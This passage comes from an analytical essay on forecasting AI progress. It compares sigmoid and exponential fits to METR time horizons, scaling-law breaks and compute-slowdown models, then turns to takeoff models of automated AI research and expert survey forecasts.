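Here *t* is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve grows almost exponentially at first, then reaches an inflection point at half the ceiling, after which each month adds less than the one before. Ge and colleagues found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had put it far in the future.

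They also built a model with two parts, because they think that the ability of base models levelled off and that training models to reason then kept progress going:

horizon = γ₁ × *B*(*t*) × (1 + γ₂*R*(*t*))

*B* is base ability and *R* is reasoning ability, which counts only for models that reason. With a sigmoid for each, the inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

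Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error on the data used to fit them.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two parts, both sigmoid | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 |

The last row shows that this comparison is unreliable as support for the sigmoid. The two-part exponential model becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to fit about as well as METR's curve. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks. They chose only the single sigmoid to minimise the error in the table.

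That error also depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 225, while overestimating a six-second horizon tenfold gives less than 1. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which treats equal percentage errors equally, so years of exponential growth from a low base count for much more. The choice of error measure therefore acted partly as a prior.

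Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They think continued exponential growth is plausible and mainly wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

### The forecast against later models

The single sigmoid has already failed. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point, so the curve was already above half its ceiling. METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to that point, its ceiling is below roughly four and a half hours. Seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though with a wide interval. It added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date and corrected its estimate for that model to about 12 hours in early March. Even the lower end of the corrected interval, which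 Cotra gives as 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

The two-part model allows for more growth. METR's seven-month trend, starting from GPT-5, gives a horizon of about 7 hours in early July 2026. Both parts of the model have passed their inflection points by then, so each can at most double, and the model's horizon can never exceed about 27 hours. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, or 40 hours.

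METR has changed its tasks since the February paper, so this comparison is rough. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, which could reduce 40 hours to about 17. A figure of 17 hours would still rule out the single sigmoid but not the two-part model. However, the two-part model also predicts slowing growth in the second half of 2026, and METR found no sign of it in its November update.

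These failures are much weaker evidence about whether progress will ever level off. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a plateau that is equally likely to begin at any of the next 20 doublings. If three doublings pass without one, the probability falls only to 27%. The forecast by Ge and colleagues also assumes no new breakthrough, so a defender could say that the latest models contain one. To make the forecast testable, its proponents would have to state in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

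Progress could also level off in some kinds of work but not others. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example. A forecaster might therefore assign a higher probability to a plateau in research judgement than in programming.

### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate

The sigmoid formula shows why METR distrusts the ceilings of fitted S-curves. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later barely changes the early, almost exponential part of the curve, so data from that part can't determine either number separately.

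An S-curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is exactly 10% below the exponential it started on, and one that has reached 25% is 25% below. So when the horizon is 5 hours, a curve with a 100-hour ceiling is only 5% lower than one with a 100,000-hour ceiling. METR's intervals for recent models are far too wide to show that difference. The next table assumes an initial doubling time of seven months.

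| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Date relative to inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4 months | 30 months before |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 22 months before |
| 25% | 9.3 months | 11 months before |
| 50% | 14 months | at the inflection point |
| 80% | 35 months | 14 months after |

A measurement that could be off by a factor of two either way won't clearly distinguish the curves until around the inflection point. Several good measurements could show the bend sooner, most likely as a lengthening doubling time. METR's doubling time has shortened instead, which is evidence against a single S-curve close to its ceiling. It is weaker evidence against a series of S-curves, since a new technique can speed up growth for a while before its gains run out. Moss's S-curve, which levelled off below a one-month horizon, has the same difficulty with its ceiling.

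### Scaling laws and how they bend

Researchers have a better record of predicting how AI improves within controlled experiments. A scaling law relates a model's error *y* to an input *x*, such as training compute or the amount of data. The usual form is a power law:

y = a + b*x*^(−c)

The constant *a* is the error that remains however large *x* becomes. The error above *a* forms a straight line of steepness *c* when plotted against *x* on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold increase in *x* reduces this part of the error by the same factor.

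Real curves often bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly together. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b*x*^(−c₀) × (1 + (*x*/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

The break is at d₁, and a smaller f₁ makes it sharper. The steepness is c₀ well below d₁, where the last factor is close to 1, and c₀ + c₁ well above it. Improvement is faster after the break if c₁ is positive and slower if it is negative. Each further break adds a factor and three constants.

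Caballero and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to smaller values of *x* and predicting results at larger ones. It gave the best predictions on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the best competing formula was best on 14% and 10%. But in most of these tests the fitted data included points from around a break, so the results show that the formula can predict what follows a break once there is some evidence of it.

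Predicting a break from earlier data is much harder. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples, after which error fell much faster. Even though each point averaged more than 1,000 training runs, they could predict the later results only if the fitted data included training sets of at least 720 examples. When they simulated the curve without noise, they still needed data up to about 415 examples. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

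AI forecasters have only a few dozen models to work with, and no one can train GPT-5 a thousand times to average out the noise. A smooth break would give more warning than a sharp one, because its effects begin earlier. To predict a sharp break, forecasters need evidence beyond the curve itself, such as a known limit on chip supply.

The formula can also decide the direction of a bend before any fitting. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the error of language models with a sum of two power laws:

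L(*C*) = a + b*C*^(−c) + e*C*^(−f)

If b and e are positive, the term that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates, so on logarithmic axes this curve can only flatten as compute grows. The formula by Caballero and colleagues can bend either way. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods produce only one best-fitting curve. A forecaster who uses only that curve gives no weight to others that fit almost as well.

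### Jumps and plateaus that come from the metric

In 2022, several research groups reported "emergent" abilities, which language models seemed to gain suddenly as they grew. Caballero and colleagues apply the term to any curve with at least one break. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the choice of metric can make smooth progress look like sudden emergence. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) later built on this result.

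Suppose, for example, that an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right with the same independent probability. As that probability rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a completely correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who scores only complete answers sees almost no ability and then a rapid rise. A forecaster who had tracked the individual parts could have predicted that rise, though it can still matter in practice, since a nearly correct program may be useless.

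Metrics can also produce a false plateau. Scores on a test capped at 100% must level off, even if ability keeps rising. The time horizon has no cap, but the tasks used to measure it run out. METR's May 2026 warning about measurements above 16 hours came from this limit, and Kinniment and colleagues needed much longer tasks to keep measuring progress. Before treating a flat stretch as a break, a forecaster should check whether the test still contains tasks that the best models fail.

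### Slower growth in computing power

A slowdown could also come from the inputs to AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate its effect with a simple model. The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, and efficiency improves through experiments that use compute *E*:

Y = F(*AC*)

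dA/dt ∝ *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ

The proportional growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. It can stay steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which makes algorithmic progress λ/β times as fast as growth in experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

growth of *Y* = η(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where η is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithms unchanged. Both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model η must have been constant. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

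Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. They estimated η at about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon. A constant η fitted well, but gains levelled off somewhat at the top. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute removed some of this levelling.

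The forecast is based on OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The table shows the delays relative to a forecast that extends the old trend.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon, 50% success | 4 years (2029 to 2033) |
| One-month horizon, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week horizon, 50% success, with returns to compute falling | 7 years |

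A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If growth halves at some date, a milestone that was due one year later is delayed by one year, and one that was due five years later is delayed by five. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in METR's original forecast. Doubling the doubling time delayed a one-month horizon by 4.8 years, while halving every measured horizon delayed it by only 0.6 years.

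The recent pace makes some of these delay estimates out of date. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in late November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches one month of work in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins, and 125 years in the summer of 2030. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, the 125-year date would move to 2033, a delay of about 2.7 years. With the old seven-month doubling time, the same slowdown would cause a delay of more than six years.

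The link between compute and horizons also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is about half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale, yet the rate of horizon growth roughly doubled. This evidence is indirect, because global chip sales differ from one company's research compute, and developers may have given research a larger share. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that slower chip growth will slow the horizon in proportion.

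Growth in staff could also soften a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if OpenAI kept hiring at its usual rate, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI greatly speeding up its own development without more compute would have a larger effect, but their main model rules this out by assuming that compute limits algorithmic progress. The delays they project therefore depend on giving that kind of acceleration no weight.

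The post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, like Hilton, predicts that the boost from reinforcement learning will fade. It expects the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once such training makes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. A 3.6-month doubling time is still tenfold growth a year, but the period covered by the prediction doesn't end for another year.

### Language models and changes of regime

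Forecasters who ask language models for help may get too little weight on a downward break. Merrill and colleagues tested 29 models on series in which growth speeds up and may then reverse. Each model gave five percentiles for a future value, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these forecasts with a measure that covers the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

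F(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value up to *z*, and *y* is the actual outcome. The bracket 1[*z* ≥ *y*] equals 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. A forecast scores badly if it puts much of its probability far from the outcome.

The main experiment gave the models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers. A public-health intervention later made cases fall. Models that ranked higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. In a control experiment with linear growth and the same kind of sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61, so a sudden drop alone was not enough to reverse the usual advantage of more capable models.

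The capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it further. Their 90th percentiles rose with the trend and were far too high when it broke, while their 10th percentiles hardly moved. The result also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because a break had occurred, which would make any confident extrapolation look bad. Their measles data avoid this problem because they include all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962, mild and severe. The correlation there fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.42 at 16 weeks.

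Knowing about possible breaks did not reliably help the models. Telling them that a series showed COVID-19 cases restored the advantage of the more capable ones, but naming hyperinflation made no difference, even though the models could identify the crises when asked. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

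Yes-or-no scoring hid the problem. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models were better at predicting whether a value in a strategy game would pass a threshold, but worse at predicting the value itself at long range in the same game worlds. None of the series measured AI progress, so the size of the error may not carry over to AI forecasts. But a forecaster who uses a language model to project time horizons should ask for the full distribution and check how much probability it gives to a plateau.

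## Feedback from automated research in takeoff models

Whitfill and colleagues project long delays partly because their main model does not allow AI to greatly speed up its own development. Takeoff models are built around that possibility. They can turn a steady trend into explosive growth without any jump. Whether they do depends on how strongly better AI improves the research that produces the next AI. Forecasters have little data on this, so the prior again has a large effect on the result.

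### A threshold in a smooth equation

Let *S* be software efficiency, the algorithmic part of effective compute. Most takeoff models use some version of the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithmic progress, with research effort *R* in place of experimental compute:

S′ = R × S^(1 − b)

Here *S′* is the rate at which *S* rises, and *b* measures how much harder further gains become as *S* rises. The growth rate of *S* is *R*/*S*^*b*, so if *b* is 1 and effort stays fixed, each doubling of *S* halves the growth rate. AI companies have kept progress going by adding researchers and chips.

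If AI does the research, so that effort rises with efficiency as S^a, the growth rate is proportional to S^(a − b). If *a* is smaller than *b*, growth slows as software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If *a* is larger, growth is superexponential and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth therefore changes from slowing to accelerating when the ratio r = a/b passes 1.

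In the simplest case, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *a* is 1. Then *r* equals 1/b, which is the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Records of past effort and efficiency give at least a rough estimate of this number. But *a* is higher if better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, and lower if extra researchers duplicate one another's work.

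*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, so the strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all such loops, including the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, add up to more than 1. In the equation above, the total is (1 − b) + a, so the condition is again that *a* exceeds *b*.

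If *r* is below 1, progress would slow down even if AI took over all AI research, unless companies kept adding chips. This contradicts the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

The next table assumes that *b* is 1 and that the first doubling of *S* takes four months.

| *r* | Months for ten doublings | Months until infinity |
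|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 81 | never |
| 0.95 | 47 | never |
| 1 | 40 | never |
| 1.05 | 34 | 117 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 14 |

*r* values of 0.95 and 1.05 lead to very different long-run outcomes, but the time needed for ten doublings differs by only 13 months. For most practical purposes, the size of *r* matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

The break in the trend comes from a change in *a*. While people do nearly all the research, *a* is close to 0, and growth in staff and chips determines how fast research progresses. As AI takes over, *a* rises towards its full value. Data from before that change can help estimate *b*, but contain almost no information about the later value of *a*.

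### Small shifts in *r*

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster's distribution for *r* is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first doubling still takes four months, and *b* is still 1.

| Centre of the distribution | Chance that *r* exceeds 1 | Chance of ten doublings within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 18% |
| 1.1 | 69% | 33% |

Moving the centre of the prior on *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 more than doubles the chance of an explosion and quadruples the chance of a very fast one. No existing estimate of *r* is precise enough to rule out a shift of that size.

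The width of the distribution over *r* also matters. If the centre stays at 0.9 but the standard deviation increases to 0.5, the chance of ten doublings within two years rises from 8% to 28%. A forecaster who becomes less sure about *r*, without raising their central estimate, should therefore give more weight to a very fast takeoff, and also to a very slow one.

### Ceilings on efficiency

No algorithm can improve forever, so an explosion has to end somewhere. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by

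(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

where S₀ is the starting efficiency and S_max is the highest possible one. The factor equals the share of the available doublings that remain, so it falls from 1 to 0.

In the example with an *r* of 1.2, a ceiling 20 doublings away lets growth speed up to about 2.1 times its initial rate after 13 doublings, before it slows. Without a ceiling, growth would be six times its initial rate by then. If the ceiling is only seven doublings away, growth slows from the start, even though *r* is above 1. A forecast of an explosion therefore needs both a value for *r* and a judgement about how much better software could get.

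### The bottleneck objection

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the limit on how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If coding takes 60% of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other 40%, coding ten times as fast makes the project 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

Experiments need chips, and better software doesn't increase the supply of chips. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, doubling labour alone multiplies effort by √2, so an *a* of 1.2 falls to 0.6. With *b* at 1, *r* also falls to 0.6, and there is no explosion. If experiments are even harder to replace with labour, *a* keeps falling as AI labour becomes plentiful. A takeoff could then begin with *r* above 1 and slow down partway.

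Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of temporary acceleration as likely, since elasticities need not stay constant. Besides experimental compute, they list human labour, data and the computing power for training and running AI as possible bottlenecks. Human labour could remain a bottleneck for a long time if AI stays poor at some necessary part of research, such as deciding what is worth studying.

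The main reply comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They find possible ways around two bottlenecks: training an AI system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. Better algorithms have historically also made training runs and experiments more efficient. If doubling *S* also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, *a* in the example rises from 0.6 back to 1.1. If the number of experiments grows only by a factor of √2, *a* is 0.85.

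These two values are on opposite sides of the threshold, so much depends on which experiments researchers need. Small tests need less compute as software improves. But some methods show their value only in the largest models and have to be tested at that scale, and companies tend to use efficiency gains to make their largest models better instead of cheaper. The reply is therefore strong for small tests but weak for experiments that need the largest models. Researchers could also get around the limit by choosing experiments better and learning more from each one.

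### From Davidson's 2023 model to GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model was an early attempt to include feedback from AI research in a complete forecast. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it estimates the compute needed to train AGI from comparisons with the human brain. It then divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over as effective compute grows. An important parameter is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them.

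With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than those settings assumed, and updating the settings gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. These updates moved the date by roughly a decade without resolving how strong the feedback from automated research would be.

*GATE* adopts Davidson's gap, which is the distance between the amount of effective compute at which the share of tasks AI can do starts to rise above its current level and the larger amount at which it reaches 100%. Between those two points, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, full automation takes one year with a gap of one order of magnitude and six years with a gap of six. Choosing a small gap therefore means assuming a sharp break, even if compute grows smoothly.

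The equation for software in GATE is

S′/S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where φ has the role of *b*, *I* is spending on software research, and θ and λ set how much that spending achieves. AI does not appear in this equation as a researcher. It automates work throughout the economy, and the extra output pays for more research and more chips. Hardware has a matching equation, except that better chip designs improve only new chips, while better software improves every chip already in use.

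This loop faces more physical obstacles than a software-only loop. In GATE, costs rise more than quadratically with how fast the economy adds chips. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and chips lose about 30% of their value each year. The model also limits total computing by how much heat the Earth can shed. With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cautions that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model the period after full automation well.

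GATE also has an optional setting in which investors don't know how much compute full automation requires. They start with a prior, invest accordingly and update their beliefs as AI improves. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to discourage investment and slow automation. In that version, investors with a low prior on a break build fewer data centres, which delays the break.

### Explosions in software alone

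In the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden examine what happens once AI has automated AI research and the supply of chips stays fixed. They give *r* a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and 58% of the probability above 1. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

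Multiplying both ends of the range by five sixths would lower the median to 1 and the share above the threshold to 50%. A small shift matters less here than in the table above because the range is wider. Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of *r* mainly on how quickly AI systems have become more efficient at reaching the same performance. They then raise it because better algorithms also improve the best performance that a given amount of compute can achieve. They rely more on judgement for how much AI speeds up research when automation begins and for how far software can still improve.

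The AI Futures Project instead focuses on research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In its takeoff model, an Automated Coder appears first and makes experiments faster to carry out. The next stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. The final stage leads to superintelligence, which the project places, on virtually all cognitive tasks, twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

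The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve a taste-only singularity. In this case, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come sooner than the last, with no help from better coding or more chips. In the equation used so far, each doubling of *R* takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before, which makes it possible to compare the project's results with other estimates of *r*. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 2. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each takes 1.2 times as long, which corresponds to about 0.8.

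This change in the median moved the model across the threshold. It came mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the forecasters based on how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. The uncertainty remained large. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, successive doublings still got faster, and in 17% the effect was at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model.

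The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts are 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines, and expects disagreements about how to model takeoff to matter more than new evidence about its parameters.

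| Model | Inputs that rest largely on data | Inputs that rest largely on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed for AGI, gap between 20% and full automation |
| GATE | Chip prices, depreciation, past algorithmic progress | Compute needed for full automation, size of the gap, ceiling on software |
| Davidson and Houlden | Past gains in efficiency | Initial speed-up, distance to the ceiling |
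| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, pace at which AI has passed through the human range | How well that pace carries over to taste, value of the best researchers' taste |

The last column contains most of the parameters that decide whether progress accelerates after automation. The better-measured inputs mostly determine when automation begins.

### Has the feedback begun?

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at leading AI companies. Wide use alone is weak evidence that research is accelerating, because even if AI does most of the coding, other work can still limit the overall pace (Amdahl's law).

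Google DeepMind seemed to be in that position in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

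A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this involves AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, and links the method to the company's faster launch schedule.

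The two accounts are compatible. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while the rate of improvement stayed constant, especially if other inputs were growing more slowly than before. Companies can also release models more often with a smaller improvement in each. The October report deserves more weight because it includes a measured trend, while a chief executive might make the November remark whether or not progress had accelerated. But the report is evidence about only one company, and METR assessed Anthropic that same month and found that progress was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

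Even a confirmed doubling of speed would not show that *r* exceeds 1. If AI doubled research effort once and effort then stayed at that level, growth would double, then decline as further gains got harder. With *b* at 1, growth would return to its old rate once *S* had doubled. Showing that *r* exceeds 1 would require a speed-up that keeps growing without a matching increase in chips or staff.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the loop directly. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which implies an *r* of about 0.6. They add that the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

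The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. A METR study found that people systematically overestimated such gains, which makes the true figure more likely to be lower. But the estimate leaves out research taste, which could make it too low.

### A measurement of taste

*TasteVal* tests part of what that estimate leaves out. On eight AI research tasks, an AI system designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments on a single chip. The system's compute multiplier measures how much less computation it needs than the best human expert on each task. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every 3 months since.

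The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. AI systems have quickly become better at reaching an expert's result early, but their ability to improve on that result has grown more slowly. A takeoff would require them to keep making discoveries long after surpassing what human experts could find, so the slower trend may be the better guide to its later stages.

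None of 540 final submissions by AI systems, and none of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, contained a component that was new to the literature. This suggests that AI has improved mainly by tuning and combining known methods, so progress could slow once the easy combinations run out. However, the human experts didn't invent anything new either. The tasks allowed only 40 hours of chip time and may not have required new methods.

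The tasks also come with a fast, accurate score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values. Because the two drops were similar, they gave no sign that taste improves more slowly on messier problems, but four tasks are too few to be sure. The results may also understate what the AI can do. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an average human run, so spending more on the AI might have improved its results considerably.

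TasteVal does not test the choice of problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems for research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The systems matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. The test is demanding and slightly unfair because a good idea that nobody published earns no credit, but the results give a reason to doubt that every part of taste is improving as fast as the part TasteVal measures.

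*TasteVal* tests how much its benchmark's recent trend could matter by putting it into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. Those settings assume that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while in the recent trend it doubles every 4.6 points.

| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
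| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

These figures assume that the trend continues, that it applies to research at the largest AI companies and that the untested parts of taste improve equally fast. The 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the data don't exclude Kokotajlo's earlier value. A forecaster who gives a 30% weight to the new trend applying in full, and otherwise keeps Kokotajlo's settings, would put the chance of a taste-only singularity at 62%. The benchmark narrows the disagreement over one parameter, but forecasts now depend on a judgement about whether eight small tasks resemble frontier research, which has in large part replaced the earlier guess about taste.

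If AI does all the research, adding the same trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues makes progress self-sustaining across most of their plausible range of returns to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, it is not self-sustaining anywhere in the range. People are still involved in most of DeepMind's code changes, so full automation is a strong assumption about the present.

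## What weights experts and forecasters give, and how they have fared

Most of the weights discussed so far come from a few modellers. Larger groups of experts and forecasters also give probabilities for fast and slow progress, and some of their short-range forecasts can now be checked. Few surveys include a direct question about a discontinuity, so anyone taking a weight from them has to read the questions closely.

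### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and described three states that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

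In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance software engineer and can shorten years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The table shows the average probability given to each scenario.

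| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The estimates depend on which experts are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the survey, also runs a monthly one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). When LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the main survey in February 2026, their median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main sample.

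None of these figures gives the probability of a break in the trend, because the scenarios describe levels of ability and a steady trend could reach any of them. AI's time horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026. Even at METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would pass 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work, by the end of 2030. That is far longer than the five-day jobs in the moderate scenario, although the scenario requires more reliability than the 50% success rate used to measure time horizons. The slow scenario's figure doesn't give the probability of a plateau either, because the scenario covers everything from modest progress to a complete halt.

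The wording adds another difficulty, because respondents had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match. LEAP asked a similar question, and the institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed the text after criticism to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

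The two statements can differ widely, and experts with different expectations can both answer 23%. One might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so see no chance of a majority for it. Another might see a 46% chance that half the panel chooses it and a 54% chance that nobody does.

### Dates for AGI and time horizons

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25%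 chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. The 20% chance of no AGI this century also covers regulation or a catastrophe preventing it, as well as a technical plateau.

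The panel's time horizon forecasts give more evidence of the trend its members had in mind. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies doubling about every seven months, which is METR's old trend. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 in three to four years would mean doubling every 29 to 39 months.

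Together, these medians imply a sharp slowdown, though no survey question was about one. It is possible that no single expert held both views, and some may have expected METR to run out of suitable tasks. But the near-term forecast already looked too low before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

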